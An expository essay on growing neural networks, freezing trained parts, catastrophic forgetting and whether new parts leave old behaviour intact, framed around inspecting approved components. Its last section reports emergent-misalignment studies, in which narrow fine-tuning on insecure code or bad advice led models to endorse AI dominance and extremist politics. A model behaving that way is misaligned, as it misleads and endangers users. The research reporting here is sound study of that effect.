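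Hinton calls AlexNet the moment "the dam broke", although the shift had begun earlier. The 2015 review article "Deep learning" said that most computer vision researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes this, noting that convolutional networks running on graphics processors won a traffic sign contest in 2011 with half the error rate of humans.

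This second decline is the clearest case of a method being replaced without being shown to fail. Layerwise pretraining worked, and its users dropped it when a simpler procedure worked as well. (Today, "pretraining" a language model means a long first stage of training all its weights together.) There is less evidence about the decline of the first constructive algorithms, because few people compared them directly with the methods that came next.

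### How deep end-to-end training became reliable

The simpler procedure depended on several changes that kept the error signal usable in deep networks. The older sigmoid activation function has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer. After ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. The ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the signal for those inputs. Better rules for random starting weights keep signals from fading or exploding when training starts. A residual connection adds a block's input x to the result of its layers, f(x). The slope of the sum is 1 + f′(x), so the error signal still gets through even if f′(x) is close to zero.

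Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, addressed a problem very similar to Fahlman and Lebiere's moving target problem. Wang and Raj explain that when training changes the lower layers, it also changes the inputs to the layers above, which then have to adapt. For each unit, the method takes the values over a batch of examples, subtracts their average, divides by their spread, and then applies a scale and an offset that training can adjust. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the method works by steadying the inputs, but it clearly made training easier. Cascade-correlation had dealt with moving targets by freezing almost the whole network. Developers now found that they could train all of it at once if they limited how much the targets moved.

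Abreu notes that cascade-correlation's direct connections from the inputs to every hidden unit resemble the shortcuts in residual networks. The resemblance is not evidence that one design came from the other, but it suggests that a design feature of grown networks can be useful in networks that are not grown.

End-to-end training, which trains a whole system as one differentiable unit, was so successful that it became standard practice. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) observes that it had come to be treated as a principle. The paper argues that this can't remain the only way to train networks, but concedes that it has no finished alternative.

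### Hardware and a late rematch

Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large matrices, which favours ordinary layers. A layer of 100 units with 784 inputs requires one multiplication by a 784 × 100 matrix, and the processor can compute all 100 units at the same time. In a cascade of 100 units, each unit needs the outputs of all those before it, so the processor has to work through 100 short steps in order, even after training. The disadvantage comes from cascading, so a method that adds whole layers largely avoids it.

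Growing also changes the shape of the network during training, so software has to rebuild its plan of the computation each time. Abreu found that these changes added a large overhead. Even so, the larger cascades took half an hour or more to train, and most of that time was spent on candidates. Candidates are independent of one another, and Abreu estimates that training them in parallel would be up to eight times faster. *Forward Thinking* got its speed advantage with software optimised for ordinary backpropagation, so hardware doesn't rule out stepwise training in general.

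Abreu's thesis also provides a rare direct comparison with a fixed network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits:

| Network | Accuracy on validation data |
|---|---|
| Original cascade-correlation | Never above 70% |
| Modified version, 100 cascaded units | 92.7% |
| Modified version, 50 cascaded layers of 50 units | 92.85% |
| Ordinary network, one layer of 100 units | About 94.0% |

The first row probably understates the original method. Those networks had only about ten hidden units, and each candidate trained for two epochs, which may have been too short. The comparison between the two 100-unit networks is fairer, and there the cascade made about a fifth more errors than the other network. Making the cascade much larger hardly helped. Abreu suspects that the direct connections from inputs to outputs dominated, because with 784 inputs and ten outputs there are 7,840 of them,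 while 100 hidden units add only 1,000 weights to the readout. The two-spirals problem had only two inputs, so the hidden units mattered far more.

A small growth step can go wrong, as it did in an intermediate version that discarded the old readout whenever it added a unit. In one run, accuracy was above 90% with two hidden units but fell to 60% after the third was added, even though that unit had trained until it stopped improving. The network never got back above 85%. Starting from the old readout removed these sudden drops, but it also removed the sudden gains, and some runs stayed stuck with a poor solution.

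### A separate search for structure

Architecture search eventually replaced growing as the way to choose a network's structure. It trains each candidate structure as a complete design and compares the results, so even an elaborate search can use conventional training. The evolved image classifiers of 2017 followed this pattern. A developer can train many candidates on separate machines, whereas a growing network must finish each step before starting the next.

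Searching for a network design takes a lot of computation and can turn up few new structures. When Abreu let an evolutionary search revisit designs, only 2% of the structures it examined were absent from its starting population. When repeats were excluded, the starting population still made up more than half. Abreu concluded that having an experienced designer work by hand was often sensible and took few resources. Most developers of language models now begin with a transformer and choose its size mainly to fit the computation they have available, which leaves less of the design for a search or a growing algorithm to determine.

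### Which reasons still hold in 2026?

Nobody has tested these causes against one another, so the last column is a judgement based on how developers train networks now.

| Reason | Does it count against growing itself? | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable final size | Yes, if the algorithm chooses the size | Not where developers fix the growth schedule in advance |
| Overfitting | Little, because remedies exist | Less for language models, which see most of their text only a few times |
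| Greedy choices | Yes, if each part trains alone and then freezes | Yes, but less if all the weights train again after each growth step |
| Neural networks out of fashion | No | No |
| Regularised large networks | No, they removed a motive | Yes for accuracy, but not for cost |
| Reliable end-to-end training | No, it is a strong competitor | Yes, and it is probably the main reason |
| Hardware | Only for single units and cascades | Yes for those, but much less for whole layers or blocks |
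| Architecture search | No, it answers the same question | Partly, since the transformer has settled much of the question |

Of these reasons, cost has changed the most. In the 1990s, an oversized network wasted some hours on a workstation, but an oversized language model can waste millions of dollars, so researchers have revived growing methods to save computation. Most of the revived methods keep training the old weights after each growth step, which weakens the objection that growing is greedy. A developer who wants earlier inspections to stay valid would prefer to freeze those weights, and the objection would then apply fully.

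## What does freezing trained parts gain and cost?

Freezing has practical benefits besides keeping earlier inspections valid, but its cost depends on how much later parts need the earlier ones to change.

### What stays fixed

Fahlman and Lebiere froze units mainly for speed, since training one unit at a time avoids the moving target problem. On the problems they tried, the number of epochs grew roughly as N log N, where N is the number of hidden units in the finished network. By that rule, a network with 16 hidden units takes about 2.7 times as many epochs as one with eight. The idea of building feature detectors and then freezing them came partly from Alex Waibel's modular networks, in which people fixed the structure of each module before training.

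Storing the outputs of frozen units, as cascade-correlation does, saves computation only when training goes over the same examples many times. A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so little can be reused. Freezing still saves computation if the frozen layers lie below the trainable ones, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest trainable layer. It also saves memory, because Adam, a very common form of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight and none for frozen ones. At four bytes per number, freezing a billion weights saves eight gigabytes.

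For an inspector, the main benefit is that a frozen unit keeps computing the same function of the input, as long as everything that feeds into it is frozen too. Fahlman and Lebiere write that a feature detector "is never cannibalized". The function computed by the whole network can still change. Growth steps are also easy to undo exactly, because a developer can remove the new unit and restore a saved copy of the old readout.

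### A bend in the wrong place

The main argument against freezing is that a unit learns whatever feature helps most when it is added, and later additions may change which feature that is. Suppose, for example, that a network has to reproduce a valley with a flat floor, with outputs 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 for x = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3. The input connects directly to the output, as in cascade-correlation. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(x − t), where t is a whole number, which lets the network bend its output line at x = t. Each growth step adds the unit that gives the lowest total squared error after retraining the readout, then freezes that unit's t.

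| Bends at | Total squared error | Readout weight of the unit at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No bends | 4.86 | no unit yet |
| 0 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

With a single unit, the best place for the bend is the middle of the valley. With two, the best places are the edges of the floor, at −1 and 1, but the first unit is already frozen in the middle, so the algorithm has to add a third to get the curve right. An inspector who had approved the first unit would still be right about what it computes, but its influence on the output would have fallen from 1.54 to zero once the third unit was added.

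The remedy is backfitting, in which the algorithm refits the earlier units one at a time after each growth step while holding the others fixed. Here, it would move the first unit from 0 to −1 once the second was in place at 1, and two units would fit the curve perfectly. Backfitting comes from projection pursuit, a statistical method that estimates its nonlinear functions one unit at a time. Hwang, Li and colleagues tested that method against backpropagation in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*.

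Backfitting keeps one advantage of freezing, because each unit still has a fixed problem to solve during its turn. But any approved unit may have changed by the next growth step, so backfitting loses the advantage that matters to an auditor.

### Tests with and without freezing

Early tests of cascade-correlation gave conflicting results on freezing, which helped more on some kinds of problem than on others. Kwok and Yeung (1993), in *Experimental analysis of input weight freezing in constructive neural networks*, used a simpler design with all the hidden units in a single layer, so no hidden unit depended on another's output. On several artificial classification problems, they compared networks with and without frozen incoming weights, and also compared them with standard backpropagation.

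Kwok and Yeung found drawbacks to freezing. One, which Zhou describes in a small later study, *Comparing Casper Network with standard Feed Forward network with various training strategies*, is that the units added early are inefficient feature detectors, so the network needs more units, as in the valley example. Zhou also says that the network can become very deep, but that applies to cascades, not to the single-layer networks Kwok and Yeung tested.

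*A cascade network algorithm employing Progressive RPROP* (Treadgold and Gedeon, 1997) introduced Casper, a compromise between freezing the old weights and training all weights equally. Casper builds the same kind of cascade as cascade-correlation but never freezes any weights. It trains them with RPROP, which gives each weight its own step size. The step grows as long as the gradient keeps the same sign and shrinks when the sign changes.

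When Casper adds a unit, it gives the largest starting step size to the new unit's incoming weights, a smaller one to its outgoing weights, and the smallest to all the other weights in the network. In Zhou's version, these are 0.005, 0.0002 and 0.0001, so the new unit's incoming weights start with steps 50 times as large as those of the old weights. The new unit can learn while the rest of the network barely changes, and the old weights can still adjust to it afterwards.

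Treadgold and Gedeon report that Casper built smaller networks than cascade-correlation and that these did better on new data. According to Zhou, Casper trained more slowly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because Casper dropped both freezing and the covariance score S that cascade-correlation uses to train new units.

Hwang, You and colleagues (1996) showed in *The cascade-correlation learning* that training with that score, S, tends to produce saturated units, whose outputs sit near their upper or lower limit and hardly respond to small changes in the input. S gets larger when a candidate's output varies more widely, so training for a high S pushes the output to its limits. Saturated units are better at sorting examples into classes than at following a smooth curve, but Hwang and colleagues observed that saturation can also affect classification, including the two-spirals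 problem. Some of Casper's advantage may therefore have come from its different way of training new units.

In a later version of Casper, described in *Exploring constructive cascade networks*, Treadgold and Gedeon (1999) added a penalty on large weights. Combining it with early stopping gave better results on new data than early stopping alone. They also found a way to set the penalty's strength automatically, which did about as well as tuning it by hand and produced smaller networks on the more complex problems. The new version generalised well in a comparison with cascade-correlation on a set of practical problems, but by then the two methods differed in freezing, training score and regularisation.

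Kwok and Yeung's experiment is better evidence about freezing than the Casper results because it changed only the freezing, although its problems were artificial. Kong and Sutton's 2026 comparison of staged and adaptive networks also changed only the freezing. Freezing did worse there too, but on a series of tasks that were poorly suited to it.

### Why a frozen network need not get stuck

In the valley example, the frozen network reached zero error, although it needed an extra unit. A theorem gives a general reason for this success. *On the Optimality of Incremental Neural Network Algorithms* credits Jones with the first bound on the error of such stepwise construction and Barron with extending it to neural networks.

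The argument is short. Let f be the function the network should compute, and suppose that f is a weighted average of functions that single units can compute. Let fₙ be the network after n growth steps. The next step mixes in one new unit, g:

fₙ₊₁ = (1 − α) fₙ + αg, with α = 1/(n + 1)

The old units keep their incoming weights, and their outgoing weights all shrink by the same factor. If ‖h‖² stands for the average of h² over all inputs, and ⟨h, k⟩ for the average of h times k, the squared error after the step is

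‖fₙ₊₁ − f‖² = (1 − α)²‖fₙ − f‖² + 2α(1 − α)⟨fₙ − f, g − f⟩ + α²‖g − f‖²

The middle term is negative if the new unit errs in the opposite direction to the existing network. Since f is an average of the available units, their deviations from f cancel out, and so the middle term averages zero over those units. Let B be the average of ‖g − f‖² over the same units. At least one unit must do as well as the average, which means that for this unit the last two terms add up to no more than α²B. If the squared error was at most B/n before the step, then afterwards it is at most

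(n/(n + 1))² × B/n + B/(n + 1)² = B/(n + 1)

The bound on the squared error falls as 1/n even if old units are never revised, because some available unit can always make up for earlier choices well enough to keep the error within that bound.

Barron (1993), in *Universal approximation bounds for superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, identified a large class of functions for which the 1/n rate holds. The Fourier transform breaks a function f into waves, and the condition is that the following sum over the waves is finite:

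C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

Here f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. The constant C is large if the function contains strong, rapid variations. For inputs within a distance r of the centre, the squared error of the best network with n units is at most (2rC)²/n. Doubling a wave's frequency doubles C, so guaranteeing the same error takes four times as many units. Barron also extended the result to networks optimised step by step.

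Freezing a unit after fitting it is very different from using units never fitted to the problem. Barron also proved that features chosen in advance, with only the readout adjusted, cannot guarantee an error below the order of 1/n^(2/d) for the whole class, where n is the number of features and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, cutting the error to a tenth would take 100,000 times as many of these features, but only ten times as many fitted units.

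Earlier theorems had shown that a large enough network can approximate practically any function, but not how to build one. In *Theoretical analysis of constructive neural networks* (1993), Kwok and Yeung derived a new score for training each unit and proved that a network built greedily with it can still come as close to the target function as desired.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem bounds the error, but it doesn't show how many units a network trained end to end would need for the same result. In the valley example, freezing required three units instead of two, and the theorem allows much larger differences. *On the Optimality of Incremental Neural Network Algorithms* cites later work in which the error of stepwise methods falls, in many cases, at nearly the best possible rate as units are added. But two methods with the same rate can still need very different numbers of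 units to reach the same error.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds a good new unit at every step. In practice, the algorithm has to search for the unit's incoming weights and can settle on poor ones. Freezing limits this search to one unit's weights but does not make it easy. Barron (2016), in *Computationally feasible greedy algorithms for neural nets*, still described guaranteeing the search's success as a challenge.

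Nor does the bound cover generalisation, because it measures error against the true function and a real network learns from a limited set of examples. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out how many units to use when there are N examples and d inputs:

n ≈ C √(N / (d log N))

With four times as much data, the best number of units slightly less than doubles. Adding more units than that worsens the bound, because the difficulty of estimating the weights outweighs the gain from a more flexible network. Barron obtained similar bounds when he used the data and a penalty on complexity to choose the number of units. An algorithm that adds units until the training error is zero has no such penalty to keep it from adding too many.

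The theorem's most important limitation for modern networks is that it covers only a single layer of units, all of which receive the original inputs. In a deeper network, a layer may receive only the output of the layer below, in which case it can't recover anything that a frozen layer has discarded. Cascade-correlation avoids this problem by connecting each new unit directly to the inputs, and a transformer's residual connections reduce it.

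### Boosting kept its old parts frozen

Boosting works stepwise with frozen parts and has stayed in wide use. In its common form, it adds small decision trees, each of which sorts examples with a few yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each group. For squared error, one step is

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Fₘ₋₁ is the existing sum of trees, and hₘ is a new tree trained to predict the remaining error. The factor ν, often about 0.1, keeps each step small. The old trees and their weights in the sum stay fixed, so successive versions differ by exactly one tree. Cascade-correlation, by contrast, changes the whole readout at every growth step.

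AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, also has a strong guarantee. It trains each new classifier with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. If each new classifier is right on at least ½ + γ of the examples by weight, the share of training examples that the combination gets wrong after M steps is at most exp(−2γ²M). For classifiers that are each right on 60% by weight, γ is 0.1 and the bound after 500 steps is below 0.00005. With 10,000 training examples, that is less than half a mistake, so the combination must classify all of them correctly.

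Boosting has probably stayed in use because it avoids the worst drawbacks of freezing. Every tree receives the original inputs, so a poor tree doesn't deprive later ones of information and only adds an error that they can cancel. Trees are also quick to fit, so using a few hundred more than an ideal method would need takes little extra computation.

People mostly use boosting on tables, where columns such as age, income or blood pressure are already informative. In an image, a single pixel carries very little information about whether the picture shows a cup. The guarantee also fails when no small tree does better than chance. In the exclusive-or problem, a tree that uses only one of the two inputs is right exactly half the time, so γ is zero.

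Boosting shows that freezing can work very well when the problem doesn't require new features built from earlier ones. Freezing helps less with inspection, because the output is a sum over hundreds of small trees. A person can read each tree, but understanding them one by one doesn't reveal how they combine.

### Whole layers of image features

Deep networks build features from earlier features, but frozen features can't adapt to the ones built on them. Freezing larger pieces is one way to reduce this problem, because the units within each piece can adapt to one another before they are frozen.

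In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained each new layer together with a temporary classifier on top of it, then froze the layer, discarded the classifier and started on the next layer. When the classifier had no hidden layers, the finished network was more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, a large image collection. With one or two hidden layers in the classifier, it matched an 11-layer network of a standard design, VGG, trained end to end.

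The extra layers directly address the greedy objection. A layer that feeds a simple classifier must produce features that are useful immediately, while a layer trained beneath two temporary layers can learn features that only become useful after further processing, like the cup and spoon detectors that cascade-correlation's training did not favor. However, VGG dates from 2014, and residual networks had overtaken it well before 2019. Matching it showed that frozen layers could handle a demanding task, but not that they could match the best networks of 2019.

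Later work by Wang and colleagues, *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), clarified where the loss comes from. They split networks into modules, each trained with its own classifier and no error signal from the others. Early modules tended to discard information that later ones needed, which made the whole network perform worse. Rewarding modules for preserving information about the image reduced the problem. The modules all trained at the same time, so the study did not test freezing, but a layer trained with its own classifier and then frozen can discard needed information in the same way.

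### A transformer on frozen blocks

Bochkov (2025) applied freezing to language models in *Growing Transformers*. The networks in the main comparison have nine transformer blocks and were trained on four billion tokens. To grow a network, Bochkov trained three blocks, froze them, added three more with random weights, and repeated this until there were nine. Only the newest three blocks and the readout trained at any time. Bochkov compared the grown networks with networks of the same design whose nine blocks all trained together.

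Bochkov also varied how the network represents each input token. Normally a model learns a list of numbers for each token. The comparison included this method, a version with fixed numbers based on how the characters look, and a version in which the network receives only the token's ID number as 16 binary digits. The table gives the final perplexity on the training data.

| Input numbers | All blocks train together | Grown on frozen blocks |
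|---|---|---|
| Learned (in the grown network, then frozen after the first stage) | 3.77 | 4.04 |
| Fixed, from the visual form of characters | 3.71 | 4.12 |
| Fixed, 16 binary digits | 3.72 | 4.16 |

The left-hand column shows that fixing the input numbers barely hurts performance, even in the extreme version. The blocks above can apparently learn what the fixed inputs lack. Performance drops more when the blocks themselves are grown and frozen. With the visual inputs, perplexity rises from 3.71 to 4.12, so the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls from about 27% to 24%. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the grown network is worse in all three rows.

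In return, the grown network with visual inputs has 105.0 million trainable parameters at any one time instead of 180.5 million. Storing Adam's two averages for each of these parameters, at four bytes per average, would take 0.84 gigabytes instead of 1.44. Most of the parameters that change in a growth step are in the readout, which has about 67 million because it needs a weight from each of 1,024 features to each of 65,536 tokens. The three new blocks have about 38 million.

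In Bochkov's training records, the disadvantage of freezing seems to appear late in training. The grown network with visual inputs was ahead at every recorded point up to step 550,000, but the network that trained all its blocks had overtaken it by step 600,000. At step 650,000, the grown network's perplexity rose to 7.53, a spike typical of newly added blocks, and then recovered quickly. Between steps 600,000 and 850,000, however, its perplexity improved only from 4.21 to 4.12, while the other network's improved from 4.04 to 3.71. The grown network's last blocks seem to have added little on top of features that could no longer change.

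The difference in perplexity could also have a cause other than freezing. Bochkov did not include a network that grew in the same way but kept training its old blocks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of freezing from that of growing. The new blocks also started from random weights, and other ways of adding blocks perform better. Bochkov used the same training settings for all the networks instead of tuning them for each method. He presents the result as a trade-off between quality and memory, and recommends ordinary training to anyone who has the resources for it.

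### Adapters to loosen the frozen blocks

Bochkov expected frozen blocks to make the model increasingly rigid over a longer run, so a second experiment alternated growth with adapter training. The model took the 16 binary digits as input, grew from four blocks to 16 in steps of four, and trained on 68.9 billion tokens in total. After each growth step from the second onwards, Bochkov trained LoRA adapters across all the blocks.

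Bochkov sized these adapters to match the number of parameters trained in a growth step, about 117.5 million. In the first adapter phase, this was more than the total in the eight blocks they were adjusting, which had about 12.6 million parameters each, or roughly 101 million altogether. The adapters' inner dimension was 797 in a model 1,024 wide, so they could change the blocks almost as freely as ordinary training could.

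The finished model answered 28.9% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. It had scored 24.6% before the last adapter phase. That phase also raised the probability of sampling an instruction example from 5% to 33%, so the gain can't be credited to the adapters alone. Bochkov treats the run as a demonstration that learning can continue under these limits, not as a measurement of what growth or the adapters contribute.

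After the last phase, Bochkov merged the adapters into the blocks by adding their products to the original weight matrices. This keeps the finished model at 269.7 million parameters, but it changes the attention and feedforward weights in all 16 blocks. An inspector who had approved the blocks when they froze would have to examine them all again.

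## Does adding new parts leave old behaviour intact?

A network's behaviour can change while every old weight stays fixed, even if nobody merges adapters into the frozen blocks. Freezing stops training from overwriting what the old parts do, but it doesn't prevent the other cause of interference, which is new parts changing how the old parts' output affects the network's behaviour.

### Learning the twos and forgetting the ones

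In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on addition in two stages. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums of 1 and a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 corresponding sums with 2. After five rounds, it got only 20% of the sums with 1 right. This fell to 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15.

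People forget too, but more slowly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), and when they then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. Because the collapse in their network was so sudden, McCloskey and Cohen called it catastrophic interference. It is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

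The cause is that the same weights serve many examples. A single unit with output y = Σ wᵢxᵢ is enough to show the effect. Suppose it makes an error e on a new example x′. A gradient step of size η changes each weight by −ηex′ᵢ, which changes the output for an old example x by

Δy = −ηe Σ x′ᵢxᵢ

The sum measures how much the two examples overlap. If they have no active inputs in common, the sum is zero and the old answer stays the same. The problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 share the input for 4, so correcting the answer to one changes the answer to the other. In a deeper network, overlap between internal features has the same effect.

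Many early remedies tried to reduce the overlap. French altered training so that only a few hidden units responded strongly to each example. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many examples to learn. But networks with such sparse features are worse at handling new cases, because overlap lets a network apply what it has learned to similar ones. Another remedy was to train the network beforehand on random examples from the same domain. If the domain was regular enough, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference.

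A network that appears to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, which means some trace of the old knowledge remains. This would be little comfort to an inspector, because the network still gives wrong answers until someone notices and retrains it.

### What "never cannibalized" covers

Cascade-correlation's frozen feature detectors are never "cannibalized", but new examples can still change the output weights, so the network can lose the ability to use those detectors as it did before. Fahlman and Lebiere expected retraining on the original problem to restore the weights quickly. This retraining requires the old examples, and it may undo what the output weights have just learned unless the network trains on the old and new examples together.

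Keeping the old output weights fixed as well is still not enough. Suppose a network flags a message as dangerous whenever its output is positive. For one old message the output is +1, so the network flags it. A growth step then adds a unit that is meant for some other kind of message but also responds to this one, with an activation of 1. If its outgoing weight is −1.5, the new output is

1 + (−1.5 × 1) = −0.5

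The network no longer flags the message, although no old weight has changed.

In general, if the new unit's activation is g(x) and its outgoing weight is v, the output after the growth step is

y_new(x) = y_old(x) + v·g(x)

The old output stays the same only where the new unit outputs zero, as h₂ did for three of the four input pairs in the exclusive-or network. The old decision stays the same on a wider set of inputs, including all those where v·g(x) is smaller in magnitude than the old output. If activations lie between 0 and 1 and v is between −1 and 1, every flagged message with an old output above 1 stays flagged. An inspector can check this without knowing what the new unit detects.

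However, the check has to cover all growth steps together. Inspectors who compare each version only with the one just before it can miss a change in old behaviour that builds up over many small steps. For example, ten new units with outgoing weights of −0.15 would each pass the check on their own. If all ten respond to the old message, the output falls below zero at the seventh, and after the tenth it is −0.5, the same as before.

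### Routes around a frozen weight

Larger networks offer more ways for frozen parts to produce different behaviour:

| Route | What changes while the old weights stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Readout | Training gives old features new influence on the output, or new features outvote them |
| Later layers | A frozen layer receives different inputs because something below it has changed |
| Normalisation | New data shift the averages that the network uses to rescale its units |
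| Routing | The network sends an old input to a different part, or mixes the parts in new proportions |
| Adapters | A small trained addition alters the output of a frozen layer |

Batch normalisation can change a frozen network's behaviour, which is easy to overlook. Its running averages are not weights, so software may keep updating them after the weights are frozen. Suppose a frozen unit produces 3 for some input. If the running average is 1 and the spread is 1, batch normalisation turns the 3 into 2. If new data raise the average to 4 and the spread stays at 1, the same 3 becomes −1, and a ReLU then turns it into zero.

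In mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, adding a new part can reduce the influence of old parts without changing them. Each block contains several feedforward layers, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The block uses only the highest-scoring experts and mixes their outputs in proportions that add up to one. If two experts have equal scores, each contributes half. If a third is added with the same score and the block uses all three, each contributes a third.

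### A new column for every task

A stricter design prevents new parts from reaching the old ones. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a separate network, or column, for each of a series of tasks and froze it before adding the next. Layer i of column k computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ Uᵢ⁽ᵏ:ʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ )

The first term comes from the column's own previous layer. The second adds features from every earlier column through lateral connections with weight matrices U. These connections run only from old columns to new ones, so nothing in the first column depends on the second, and the first column's output for any given input stays exactly the same.

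Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games. They measured a network's score over its whole training on a new game, as a percentage of the score of a network that had never played another game. On 12 Atari games, progressive networks averaged 132% with two columns and 141% with four, while a network that retrained all its old weights averaged 133%. Keeping the old skill intact therefore did not hurt performance on the new games, at least by this measure. The absolute figures are optimistic because they average the best three of 25 runs for each method.

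Old features didn't always help. The worst results came when a new column relied completely on earlier columns for its visual features. An inspector's approval of a column therefore applies to the task it was trained for, and is much weaker evidence of what its features will do inside a later column.

The guarantee also requires something outside the network to identify the current task, so that the right column supplies the answer. That is easy when each task is a separate video game, but a chatbot's users can switch from cooking to chemistry within one sentence. If a learned classifier chose the column and was wrong on 3% of old inputs, those inputs could get a different answer even though no column had changed.

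Size is another limit, because in the basic design the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, although the number of units grows only in proportion to it. If every layer has n units, the tenth column has n² weights of its own in each layer and 9n² lateral weights from the earlier columns. Ten columns together have 55n² weights per layer, compared with 10n² for ten separate networks. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used less and less of their capacity, so they expected pruning could remove many of the lateral connections.

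*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) revives the design for robots and replaces each lateral matrix with two thin ones, as LoRA does. Each connection also has a gate that training can close if an earlier column doesn't help. An inspector could use the gates to measure how much a new skill draws on each old one, and so decide which earlier columns to re-examine in their new role.

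### Sharing one network

Two methods from 2017 were designed to save space. Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, retrained only the units relevant to a new task and added more if the loss remained too high. They were concerned that a feature could change its meaning, so that a detector for a zebra's stripes, for instance, might shift towards detecting striped T-shirts. If a unit's incoming weights changed too much during training, the method split the unit into two copies, one suited to the old tasks and one to the new.

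Each unit also carried a timestamp, and an old task used only the units that existed when the network learned it. Accuracy on old tasks declined slightly over time without the timestamps, but not noticeably with them. On three sets of image tasks, the finished networks performed about as well as using a separate network for each task, with 12% to 60% as many weights. But the weights used by old tasks could still change slightly, so the old behaviour was similar rather than identical.

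PackNet adds tasks without adding units. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) started with a trained image classifier, set half or three quarters of its weights to zero, and briefly retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze the surviving weights and used the freed ones for the next task. A mask for each task records which weights that task may use. They also fixed the biases and normalisation averages after the first round, so training on later tasks could not alter old behaviour by changing those averages.

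PackNet removed three quarters of the network's weights to make room for new tasks, which raised the original classifier's error from 28.4% to 30.9%. After that, the error stayed exactly the same while the network learned to identify birds, cars and flowers. A rival method, which retrained the shared weights while trying to preserve the old outputs, had an error of 39.2% on the original task by the end. PackNet took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. However, it cannot perform all its tasks at once, because the shared units produce different outputs under each mask.

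Progressive networks and PackNet preserve old behaviour exactly because they freeze the old weights and use an outside label to send old inputs along a path that no new weight affects. Most language models have no such label, so freezing the old weights would not be enough to give them the same guarantee.

### A small adapter and a broad change

Developers rarely build columns for language models. They usually fine-tune the models instead, training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often through an adapter. Experiments since 2025 show that the effects can spread far beyond those examples.

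*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model, one trained to be helpful and safe, on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including endorsements of AI dominance and extremist politics, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then reproduced it in smaller models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and reduced the trained part to a rank-1 adapter.

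Rank 1 is as small as a LoRA adapter can get. It adds the product of two lists of numbers, a and b, to a frozen weight matrix W, so a layer that receives the input x now produces

Wx + s(a·x)b

For a 512 × 512 matrix, the adapter has only 1,024 trainable numbers. It can change the layer's output only along the direction b, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. This is the flipped-output example on a larger scale. The match is rarely exactly zero, so the adapter affects nearly every input, including those unrelated to its training examples.

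In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a frozen model of 14 billion parameters and a rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. Misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began. The adapter had few parameters but a large scale factor (s = 256), so an inspector who judged the size of the increment by counting trainable parameters would have badly underestimated it.

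The same experiments give reasons for caution. Rao and colleagues at first found that only 40 examples of good advice repaired the model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad training could misalign the repaired model again. They also did not find that sudden shifts in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, reliably accompanied changes in behaviour. They saw no strong effect on a standard test that uses harmful requests. These results raise doubts about how robust and reversible the change is, but Rao and colleagues still reproduced the basic finding that narrow training on a frozen model can have broad effects.

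Askin and colleagues built 12 sets of bad examples by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained adapters on each. Misalignment spread more easily to other topics than to other tasks. Bad financial advice would therefore be more likely to spoil a model's medical advice than its summaries of financial reports. Good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, unlike in the tests by Rao and colleagues.

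Some of this may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. An inspector might use such predictions to choose which questions to test first. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules to teach the narrow task without the broad damage, but none clearly worked.

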